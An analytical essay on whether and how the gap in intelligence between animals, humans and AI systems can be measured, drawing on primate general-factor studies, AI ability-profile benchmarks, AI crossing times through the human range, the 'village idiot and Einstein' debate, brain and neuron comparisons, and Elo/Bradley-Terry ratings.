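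Later reviewers have been less willing to accept that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, concludes that intelligence does vary across species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) agrees with Macphail that non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind, but argues that they differ in degree. On this view, species differ mainly in how much experimenters must allow for contextual variables. These allowances could in principle be used to measure the gap between species, but only if someone found a way to quantify them.

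### A general factor across species

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A *general factor* summarises this pattern as a single dimension, which in humans typically accounts for about 40% of the variance across tests (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017, *The evolution of general intelligence*). If species varied in a similar way, the choice of weights would matter less, because a species that ranked high on one set of abilities would usually rank high on another.

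*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) summarises the evidence from primates. In 2006 Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson combined studies of many mental tasks in non-human primates and found a scale that ranked genera consistently in more than 80% of cases, with great apes at the top. In 2011 Reader, Hager and Laland used observations in the wild, searching more than 4,000 articles for reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extraction of hidden food in 62 species. A single factor, now called G, accounted for 65% of the variance in these counts. Its correlation with the individual behaviours ranged from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use.

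Even when one factor accounts for 65% of the variation, which of two species ranks higher can often depend on the behaviours measured. If all five behaviours correlate equally, each pair must correlate at about 0.56. A score built from two of the behaviours would then correlate at about 0.76 with a score built from the other three. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two scores would put roughly 23% of species pairs in opposite orders. These would mostly be pairs with similar scores.

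Different kinds of evidence agree to varying degrees. G estimated from observations in the wild correlates at 0.95 with an older set of learning tasks, but only at 0.48 with the measure from the 2006 study, so the two share less than a quarter of their variance. The counts may also be biased, since a species with more observers will have more reported tool use. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, expanded the data and found much the same factor after allowing for research effort. They also found that species differ most in the abilities most closely tied to G, and that these abilities evolved fastest, though this pattern is based on only five abilities.

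In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues made the most direct comparison of apes with humans by giving chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children the same battery of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, and much better on problems about communicating with others and learning from them. Any weighting of these two broad scores puts the children level with the chimpanzees or ahead, but their lead can be almost nothing or very large, depending on how much the social problems count. Because the children were toddlers, their lead also doesn't measure the gap between adults.

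Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues used the correlation between G and brain volume in 68 living primate species to estimate G for 68 extinct ones from their skulls. They found that the largest rise in G came after the human and gorilla lines separated about ten million years ago.

That finding compares the sizes of gaps, so it depends on the shape of the relation between brain volume and ability. A simpler reconstruction from 1999, by Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh, shows how. They tested 116 animals from 12 primate genera on how well they adapt when a rewarded choice stops paying off, and estimated the scores of extinct human relatives with the formula

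score = 0.05 × cranial capacity in cm³ − 7.2.

If ability rises linearly with brain volume, at 5 points per 100 cm³, the step from a monkey's brain (100 cm³) to a chimpanzee's (400 cm³) adds 15 points, and the step from a chimpanzee's to a human's (1,300 cm³) adds 45. If ability rises with the logarithm of volume instead, the first step is larger than the second, because volume doubles twice in the first and about 1.7 times in the second. No living primate besides humans has a brain anywhere near 1,300 cm³, so scores from monkeys and apes can't show which relationship holds up to that size.

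### Why a shared factor doesn't give a shared unit

A general factor only describes how scores vary together within the group that produced it. Even if humans and chimpanzees each have a clear general factor, those factors would not measure the gap between the two species.

Suppose one more unit of general ability adds five points on each of two tests among humans, but among chimpanzees it adds five points on the first test and only one on the second. The average human leads the average chimpanzee by 20 points on both tests. At the human rate, that lead is four units on either test, but at the chimpanzee rate it is four units on the first test and 20 on the second. So even though general ability is real in both groups, it doesn't settle the distance between them. The groups can be compared only if the same ability produces the same scores in both, a condition psychologists call *measurement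 invariance*.

The differences between groups may also have different causes from the differences within them. Chimpanzees might differ from one another mainly in health and upbringing, while humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in language. A factor built from differences among chimpanzees would then leave out most of what separates them from humans.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues favour the view that G is the ordinary human factor scaled up to species. They cite a correlation of 0.918 between the two sets of estimates, but this holds only for tests on which both individuals and species vary enough. They argue that on other tests, too many subjects score near the top or bottom for the factor to show. Burkart and colleagues are more cautious and say researchers still need to check whether such factors in primates reflect general intelligence. *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence*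 (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2020) calls the results of animal test batteries inconsistent, though with some similarities to humans.

Even a perfect match between the two factors wouldn't give the scale equal units. The behaviours would probably correlate whether they were measured as raw counts or as logarithms, so finding a general factor doesn't show which spacing is right. The primate studies therefore support a rough order of species, with the great apes above other non-human primates, but give much weaker support to claims about how far apart the species are.

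### A difference of degree or of kind

Some people doubt that the gap between humans and other animals has a size, because they think it is a difference in kind. Macphail asked whether humans learn to talk because they are more intelligent, or are more intelligent because they learn to talk. If general intelligence were enough for language, he reasoned, it should be possible to teach some animal at least the rudiments. Apes had learned large vocabularies of signs, but Macphail thought these might be simple associations that every vertebrate can form. He took the ability to form sentences as the test, and in 1987 no claim that an animal had passed it was generally accepted.

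The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human intelligence differs in degree from that of other animals. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human uniqueness to a single adaptation such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. Researchers tend to propose an adaptation from their own specialty, and an adaptation for grammar wouldn't explain why humans are also better at mathematics and making tools. Humans even outperform other primates at remembering simple objects and sequences.

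Cantlon and Piantadosi propose instead that humans have a greater *information capacity*, the amount of information the mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They predict that other species will partly succeed at tasks thought to be unique to humans, that humans will measurably outperform them in basic memory and learning, and that small increases in capacity can produce new kinds of behaviour. A puzzle-box study fits the first two predictions. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children copied the three-stage solution.

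A difference of degree could look like a difference of kind. If a rule relates three things that the learner must keep in mind at once, an animal that can hold only two will never learn it, however long it trains. Room for one more item would take the animal from complete failure to success.

Someone who believes that humans have a special device can accept much of this evidence. Animals might manage the easy version of a task in a different way from humans, so their partial success doesn't show that they use the same mechanism. Language may also help people remember things even when the task involves no words, just as Macphail suspected it helps with problem-solving in general. The human lead in simple memory would then result from language, rather than explain language without a special device. Testing children too young to think with language would help to separate the two accounts, but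 Macphail pointed out that nobody knew at what age children start using language to think.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the difference between humans and other animals rests on a quantity, the amount of information they can process per second. This quantity has a true zero, so in principle one could say that humans have some multiple of a chimpanzee's capacity. But that multiple would not measure the gap in ability, because the theory implies that a small difference in capacity can make a large difference in what an animal can do. Cantlon and Piantadosi also suggest that capacity rises exponentially with the density of neurons, so equal steps in density would be unequal steps in capacity. They do not claim to have found a single scale of intelligence. They hold that species are too specialised for one definition of intelligence to cover them all, and that differences between species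 may not have the same causes as differences within one.

Macphail's view doesn't rule out a common scale either. He thought that acquiring language raises general problem-solving far above the level of other animals, and how far it does so is a matter of degree. A difference in kind prevents measurement only if the two sides do nothing that can be compared.

### A scale for each ability

Crossing profiles are common among AI systems too. Zhou and colleagues, whose method gives each system eighteen scores, tested fifteen language models on 16,108 questions. One version of Meta's Llama, with 405 billion parameters, got 68% right. A much smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 14 billion parameters, got 70%. Judged by that one number, they look like near equals. But the profiles showed that very large models were strongest on knowledge, while small models trained to reason step by step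 were weaker on knowledge and did well on logic and quantities. (All fifteen models are now old, but the problem isn't.)

To build the profiles, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each ability, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the rubrics to rate how much of each ability every question requires. A system's score on an ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other ability. The Llama model, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding harder questions to the test lowers a system's percentage correct but should leave this score about the same. Unlike a capability index, which statisticians fit to many models at once, the score doesn't depend on which other systems are tested.

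The demand ratings contain information that a model's average score doesn't. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings alone which questions a given model would get right. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen, it scored 0.75 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions scored 0.69. Predicting from a model's average score alone gives 0.5, because the average is the same for every question.

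Zhou and colleagues designed the scales as ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They chose the levels so that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, a tenfold drop with each level. They concede that the rubrics show only ordered examples and that the raters give only whole numbers. They still treat the levels as more than a ranking, because they designed the scales this way and because researchers commonly do so once a scale has five or more levels.

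However, Zhou and colleagues' explanation of "twice the demand" doesn't work. They say that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But a system with a score of 4 has even odds at level 4, and the logarithm of even odds is zero. Going from level 2 to level 4 therefore takes the logarithm from a positive number to zero, not to half that number. On the curves they fit, equal steps in level change the logarithm of the odds by equal amounts. That would make the levels an interval scale, provided these curves are more than a convenient shape, but an interval scale doesn't justify saying "twice".

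### Anchoring the levels to people

Even if the levels are evenly spaced within each ability, a level may be a bigger step in one ability than in another. Romero and colleagues checked this by comparing the rated levels of test questions with their estimates of the share of people who could answer them. If the design had worked, that share would have fallen by a factor of ten with each level, for every ability.

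| Ability | How many times rarer each level is | How many times rarer after four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the amount of work in a question) | 32 | about 1 million |
| Attention | 17 | about 84,000 |
| Original design, all abilities | 10 | 10,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 680 |
| Comprehension | about 1 | almost no change |

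One level of volume is a bigger step than two levels of knowledge. For social reasoning, more people succeeded at higher levels than at lower ones, probably because there were few questions at the top. Averaging the uncorrected levels would have given the abilities hidden weights, like averaging memory and reasoning tests marked out of different totals. Once Romero and colleagues put the abilities on a common scale, current AI stood higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other abilities.

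The correction depends on the accuracy of the language models' estimates. To check these, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and had them predict the success rate of everyone who took the test. On a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models would have tracked which TIMSS questions were hard better by repeating the numbers they were given.

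With better estimates, the method could solve the problem of units by expressing scores for both memory and reasoning as degrees of rarity among people. Comparisons between them would then not depend on how an examiner marked the tests. The problem of weights would remain, because the rarity of a score doesn't show how much the ability matters. If one system matches the best person in a thousand on knowledge and the best in ten on reasoning, and another does the reverse, they are equally intelligent only if knowledge and reasoning matter equally.

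The scale is also hard to apply to animals, because all its questions are written text, which no mouse or chimpanzee can read. Translating them into tasks with levers and food would bring back Macphail's contextual variables, and the scale's zero would still be too high. A task that every human can do has a rarity level of zero, so all such tasks count as equally undemanding. Yet many of the abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees, such as speaking in sentences, are ones that nearly every human has. The scale can measure a gap between two AI models that differ on hard questions, but most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans lies at or below its zero.

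## The gap measured by the effort or time needed to cross it

No mouse can sit a written test, but evolution produced the mouse, and engineers can try to build a machine that matches it. One can therefore define the distance between two levels of intelligence as the work needed to get from the lower to the higher, or as the time this takes at a stated pace. If engineers needed thirty years to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level and three more to reach human level, the first gap would be ten times the second. (People use the same idea when they call a new AI model worth six months of progress.)

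Suppose that the three systems that scored 10, 20 and 40 appeared in 2000, 2010 and 2013. Rescaling the scores could make the second gap larger or smaller than the first, but the gaps in time would still be ten years and three years. A monotone rescaling changes the scores and the levels together, so it can't change the date when a system reaches a level. Gaps in time also add up, as lengths do, and have a true zero. Measuring gaps this way requires only that people can tell when a system has reached each level.

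However, the years measure how hard a gap was to cross for whoever crossed it. Suppose ten researchers cross one gap in twenty years, and then two hundred researchers cross the next in five. The first gap is four times the second in years, but the second is five times the first in researcher-years (1,000 against 200). Researcher-years leave out computing power, which also contributes to progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an experiment with old and new versions of the chess program Stockfish, attributes 30–50% of a decade's progress in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

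Chess programs and human learners cross the same levels at different paces. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and programs passed the top humans in 2005. Magnus Carlsen needed at most eight years to climb from a rating of 2000 to grandmaster strength.

If a gap's size is defined as the effort needed to cross it, we also can't ask whether steps of the same size are getting harder, because a harder step is by definition a larger one. Thorstad's evidence that each doubling of transistors took more research than the last would then mean that the doublings were getting larger. Anyone who wants to know whether research brings diminishing returns needs a measure of effort and a separate measure of what it achieved.

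### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known claim about the size of an intelligence gap is that all humans are close together. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) draws intelligence as a line that has the mouse, chimpanzee, "village idiot" and Einstein near its left end, the last two side by side, and continues far to the right. In everyday life, by contrast, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top.

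Yudkowsky's reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. He says the "brain-design-distance" between them is far smaller than the one between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he himself had grown up on science fiction about brains the size of planets.

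If planet-sized brains are possible, the human range of intelligence is small compared with the range of possible intelligence above it. But their possibility doesn't show the other half of the claim, that the human range is small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot.

The other half matters for how quickly AI would pass through the human range. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains that, if the claim is right, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The claim also affects definitions of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's unit is the gap between the median professional and the best, while Chalmers's is the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. If Yudkowsky is right, the first unit is a small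 fraction of the second, and a machine could count as superintelligent by the project's definition while falling far short of Chalmers's AI++.

### How long machines took

AI Impacts, a project that researches the history and future of AI, tested the claim against the historical record. In *The range of human intelligence*, it proposes to measure intelligence by how hard it is to build a machine that has it. If the human range were narrow in this sense, machines should have crossed it quickly. The dates below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on Go, draughts, StarCraft (a video game) and ImageNet (a test of recognising what is in a picture).

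| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner level | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | under 19 | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 14 or more | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The starting date for chess comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. The end date is the year a program's rating, 2902, passed Garry Kasparov's, 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, and ending the count at that match would shorten the crossing to forty years. In draughts, the program Chinook took the title in 1994 because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill after six drawn games, so it may not yet have been the better player.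 Still, no plausible correction would reduce these crossing times from decades to days.

ImageNet is the exception, but its human levels are makeshift. AI Impacts took the beginner's score from five people who tried the test, whose median was 81% correct. The top human score is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. Nobody competes seriously at labelling pictures. If people did, machines might have taken longer to pass through the human range.

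The years also include time when few people were trying. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their StarCraft project in November 2016. About eighteen of the twenty-one years had passed by then. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, another attempt to collect crossing times, lacks dates for when some programs passed beginners because researchers had tested those programs only against experts.

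A more basic difficulty is that Yudkowsky's claim compares two gaps, and most of these games let us measure only one. Chimpanzees don't play chess, so there is no chimpanzee level from which to time a program's progress to the human range. The first complete chess program already played about as well as a human beginner. Taken at face value, that would make the distance from nothing to the village idiot zero and the human range infinitely larger. The ImageNet result favours Yudkowsky, because programs spent at least fourteen years below the level of an untrained human and three within the human range. This is only one test, with improvised human scores, so it is weak evidence to set against the games, but it is the closest in the table to the comparison he had in mind.

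AI could cross the human range faster in a newer field than it did in chess even if the range is no narrower there, because AI companies now spend vastly more on researchers and computers than chess programmers ever did. Suppose forecasting bots went from beginner level to the level of the best professionals in five years, compared with 49 years in chess. It would be unclear how much of the effort went into forecasting, because the companies spend this money on general-purpose models, which improve at forecasting, programming and mathematics together.

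General-purpose models come closer than chess programs to what Yudkowsky was talking about. AI Impacts warned that most of its cases were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently. But testing the claim on general intelligence would require a date when AI reached the village idiot's level overall, and there is no such date for a system that is far ahead of him on some abilities and behind on others.

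### Why similar brains might perform so differently

Machines took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. AI Impacts argues that this could happen even if human brains are nearly identical, because the similarity of two designs is a poor guide to how hard it is to get from one to the other. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will differ in ability whether or not the human brain is hard to improve. Similarly, a machine gets worse when a random part breaks, and adding a random part rarely improves it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a living one, but an engineer who had built the first would not necessarily find it easy to build the second.

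This is a good reply to the argument from anatomy. A few breakages may be enough to turn an Einstein into a village idiot, while the reverse may take a great deal of design, and we can't tell how hard either change is by counting the differences between the two brains. AI Impacts makes the same point about runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs although the fastest run 100 metres in half the time mediocre ones take.

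Its other evidence for a wide human range is weaker. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. But output need not be proportional to ability, just as Zidane's earnings need not be. AI Impacts also says it isn't clear how much of such differences comes from general ability rather than learning.

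Alexander accepts the point about mutations but thinks it doesn't explain the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. He tries several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that brains are built for something other than chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be emulating a chess computer in this laborious way, while a good one may have found how to use more of the brain. Differences in chess skill would then reflect how much of the brain a person can apply to the game. Alexander objects that driving relies on seeing and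 moving, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another explanation is that machines never have a human level of skill. A self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes but drive very badly on ice, and its average skill would fall within the human range. Alexander is surprised that the average falls there so often. A commenter on the essay suggested that this is because people only hold contests between humans and machines at tasks where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. If so, crossing times taken from famous contests will be biased towards long ones.

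Alexander favors the explanation that Hofstadter was right. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI improves at a constant rate and reaches chimpanzee level in five years, it gains 4 points a year. It then takes seven and a half years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot, and another thirty-seven and a half to reach Einstein. The village idiot is still far more intelligent than any chimpanzee, but AI spends most of the time within the human range.

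The scores are invented, and the prediction assumes equal progress in points each year, which requires an interval scale that nobody has. Alexander also cautions that if humans are so far beyond chimpanzees, evolution covered an enormous distance in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. The gap therefore looks much smaller when evolution crosses it than when engineers do.

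### Evolution as the builder

Yudkowsky (2013) uses evolutionary time to measure effort in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He argues that if improving a brain became ten times harder at each stage, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

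Yudkowsky acknowledges the objection that these are just three named fossils, and that the first interval may have brought ten times as much improvement as the second. He replies that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes seem to have changed at a steady or moderately rising rate. His reply is a judgement about how much was achieved in each period, so it again raises the original problem of measuring gaps in intelligence.

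Years aren't equal amounts of evolutionary work either. As early humans did more with their brains, competition between them probably turned more on intelligence, so selection for it grew stronger. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that it grew a thousandfold, which would make the work done since *Homo erectus* comparable to everything before it. He doubts this, because human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs, and because evolution has trouble hurrying. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about

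2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

to spread through a population of *N*, and has only a 2*s* chance of spreading at all. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations and a 6% chance. If each improvement is useful only once the last has spread, 300,000 generations leave room for about 340 of them in a row. Many unrelated improvements can spread at the same time, though, so stronger selection could still have packed more change into recent periods. Yudkowsky accepts that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans may be larger than its share of the fossil record suggests.

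Even a perfect measure of evolution's effort would not show how much effort engineers would need. Yudkowsky says it would be astonishing if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, and humans share most of their brain structures with chimpanzees, so engineers who had completed the first stage should not struggle with the second.

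He also gives the best objection, which is that engineers might find the early stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier, so that both could take about eighty years. He considers this improbable because nothing we have observed points to such an irregularity. Yet his own example of the wheel shows that a task can be much harder for evolution than for engineers, since evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times and people make them easily. He adds that if the two stages did take equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Language models fit that description fairly well, since nobody built an artificial chimpanzee first and then added language. The order in which evolution produced these abilities is therefore weak evidence about which of them engineers will find hard.

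### Brain size and neuron number

Brains use a lot of energy, so their size might show how much evolutionary effort went into intelligence. The *encephalization quotient* compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Alexander gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). Alexander says he doesn't know which comparison to use.

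Alexander also compares brain volumes among humans, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³ in a sample of 46 men. Chimpanzees' brains measure 275 to 500 cm³. He suggests that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein might therefore equal the difference between the idiot and a chimpanzee, but by his figures it is somewhat smaller, at 450 cm³ against at least 550. More importantly, brain volume is a poor guide to ability among people. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation, and notes that the mathematician John von Neumann didn't need a head twice the normal size. Alexander agrees that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient rather than smaller.

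Brain size is somewhat better evidence about the step between species, but mainly about its direction. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, better brain circuits would have let our ancestors do the same thinking with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that larger brains were still bringing benefits. He concedes that this gives almost no idea how large the benefits were, since most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work.

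Counting neurons corrects some of the errors of measuring brain volume. Elephants have about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain, humans about 25,000 and some birds up to 200,000, according to Alexander's essay *Neurons And Intelligence*. That may explain why crows do so well with such small brains. But the result depends on which neurons are counted. An elephant has 97% of its neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates its steps, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports. Counting only cortical neurons solves the problem with elephants but ranks pilot whales above humans, with about twice as many.

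Comparing primates with one another avoids most of these problems, because their neuron numbers rise roughly in proportion to brain size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 6.4 billion neurons in the brain of a rhesus macaque and 86 billion in a human's, and estimated 28 billion for a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees therefore have about 4.4 times as many neurons as macaques, and humans about 3.1 times as many as chimpanzees. Although the first ratio is larger, chimpanzees don't dominate macaques. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues more broadly that more intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones; lions and leopards, for example, sometimes kill chimpanzees.

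The last step had far larger consequences than earlier steps with the same multiple of neurons, but human history suggests that this is misleading evidence of a larger step in intelligence. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 200,000 years and have farmed for only about 12,000. For most of that time, the gap in neurons between humans and chimpanzees was the same as it is today, but the gap in power over the world was a small fraction of its present size. The gap in power grew as people accumulated more knowledge and more of them shared it.

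Individual brains still matter in that account. Yudkowsky imagines a critic replying that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. If accumulating knowledge requires both language and a certain level of intelligence, a modest step that supplied whichever was missing could have had enormous effects.

It is harder to say whether another such step lies above us. Yudkowsky describes a world in which a thousand beings who pass on 1% of what they learn outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything can't outdo a hundred million who pass on 1%. In that world, most of the gain comes from starting to share knowledge, and humans have already made that gain. As evidence against this, he cites the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but still seems to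 have brought larger gains than either.

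## The gap measured by odds of winning or by search cost

Time and effort measure how hard a gap was to cross, which depends on who crossed it. A contest compares two players directly, whatever it took to train or build them. Chess players have long measured the gap between them by how reliably one beats the other, and people now rate AI models the same way. But a machine far ahead of its rivals has no opponent that can test it. One can then grade the machine by the problems it solves, if there is a way to calculate how much search each problem requires.

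### Strengths and ratings

Elo ratings, the standard in chess, rest on the Bradley-Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced this model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each player a strength π, which is a positive number, and sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A player of strength 10 therefore beats a player of strength 1 ten times in eleven, or at odds of 10 to 1. The odds always equal the ratio of the two strengths. An Elo rating R is the logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted to give convenient numbers:

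R = 400 × log₁₀ π + constant.

In terms of ratings, the same probability is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The odds depend only on the lead, so the zero point is a convention, and a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. In chess, the zero point is set by fixing the ratings of some historical players, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017).

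Consider three players rated 1200, 1600 and 2000.

| Player | Elo rating | Strength | Lead over the previous player in Elo | Lead in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 1 | – | – |
| B | 1600 | 10 | 400 | 9 |
| C | 2000 | 100 | 400 | 90 |

Suppose B beats A at odds of 10 to 1, C beats B at 10 to 1, and C beats A at 100 to 1. In Elo, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If we instead measure strength so that the ratio between two players gives the odds of winning, the second gap is ten times the first. No game could show which scale is right, because both predict the same results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives this as the reason it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially.

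Each scale has an advantage. A lead of 400 Elo points means the same odds at every level, whereas a lead of 9 in strength means odds of 10 to 1 between players of strength 1 and 10, but barely better than even between players of strength 100 and 109. The strength scale has a true zero, which is a player who always loses. Lewis notes that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, so "twice as strong" has a definite meaning. But if the size of a gap is supposed to determine the odds, it has to be measured by the ratio of strengths or the difference in Elo, and by either measure the two steps in the table are equal.

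### Testing whether the gaps add

Elo ratings have an advantage over most scales of ability because we can use game results to test whether the gaps add up. For any three players i, j and k, the log-odds of i beating j plus the log-odds of j beating k must equal the log-odds of i beating k (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022, *On the Limitations of Elo*).

Requiring odds to multiply rules out some alternatives, such as a bell curve. Arpad Elo assumed that strength follows a bell curve when he developed his chess rating system in the 1950s, according to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023). On that assumption, if B beats A at 10 to 1 and C beats B at 10 to 1, C should beat A at about 260 to 1, rather than the 100 to 1 that multiplying the odds gives. Lewis reports that chess moved to the current formula because weaker players won more often than the bell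 curve predicted.

The requirement that gaps add can also fail. Bertrand and colleagues describe a type of game in which the players have a clear order but Elo ranks them wrongly. Suppose Ana beats both Ben and Cleo 55% of the time, while Ben beats Cleo 95% of the time. For the gaps to add, Ana would have to beat Cleo 96% of the time, not the 55% in this example. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put Ben about 77 points above Ana and predict that he wins 61% of their games, though he wins 45%.

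Ratings also depend on the other players in the pool. If seven more players exactly like Ben join, Ana's rating rises above his, even though their own games haven't changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding near-copies of a player can distort Elo ratings in general. It also cites evidence from Go programs, and even human chess, of cycles in which one player tends to beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. In a perfect cycle like rock-paper-scissors, no player is ahead overall, and the ratings can't show who is likely to beat whom.

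According to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), you can't measure a gap by subtracting ratings from separate pools of players. If humans play only humans and machines play only machines, any gap between humans and machines is consistent with the ratings.

### Engines that never lose

The best chess engines now never lose to people. If an engine would win every game however many it played, its odds of winning would be infinite, and so would its lead in both strength and Elo. But actual records are finite, and a thousand straight wins show only that the odds are probably better than about 330 to 1, a lead of at least 1,000 Elo points. To get a definite figure, one can rate the engine against weaker engines, and those against still weaker ones that sometimes lose to people. Adding up these leads assumes that the rule for adding gaps holds over the whole distance, and that assumption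 can no longer be checked with games between people and the top engine.

Even if the odds were known to be a million to one, it isn't clear that the engine would be a million times better at chess. Lewis points out that engines find moves beyond any human, but win mainly because people eventually make a clear mistake and engines don't. Avoiding mistakes is part of playing well, but perhaps far from all of it.

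The odds also depend on how the game turns ability into results. Suppose one player wins 60% of games against another, with no draws, which is a lead of about 70 points. If they play matches of 101 games instead, the better player wins about 98% of the matches, a lead of about 670 points, though neither player's ability has changed. The longer format also changes the ratio between gaps. Two players with twice the lead in single games, about 141 points, are about 1,820 points apart in matches, which is 2.7 times the first pair's gap.

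Lewis gives a similar example from hiring. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will choose her almost every time, while one who can reliably detect only differences of 50% or more will choose Bob nearly as often. The gap between them, measured by their odds of getting the job, is enormous with the first employer and tiny with the second.

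The same problem affects ratings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, fits a Bradley-Terry model to their votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A 400-point lead means people prefer one model's answers ten times as often as the other's. The higher-rated model's answers might be much better, or only slightly better in a way that nearly everyone notices.

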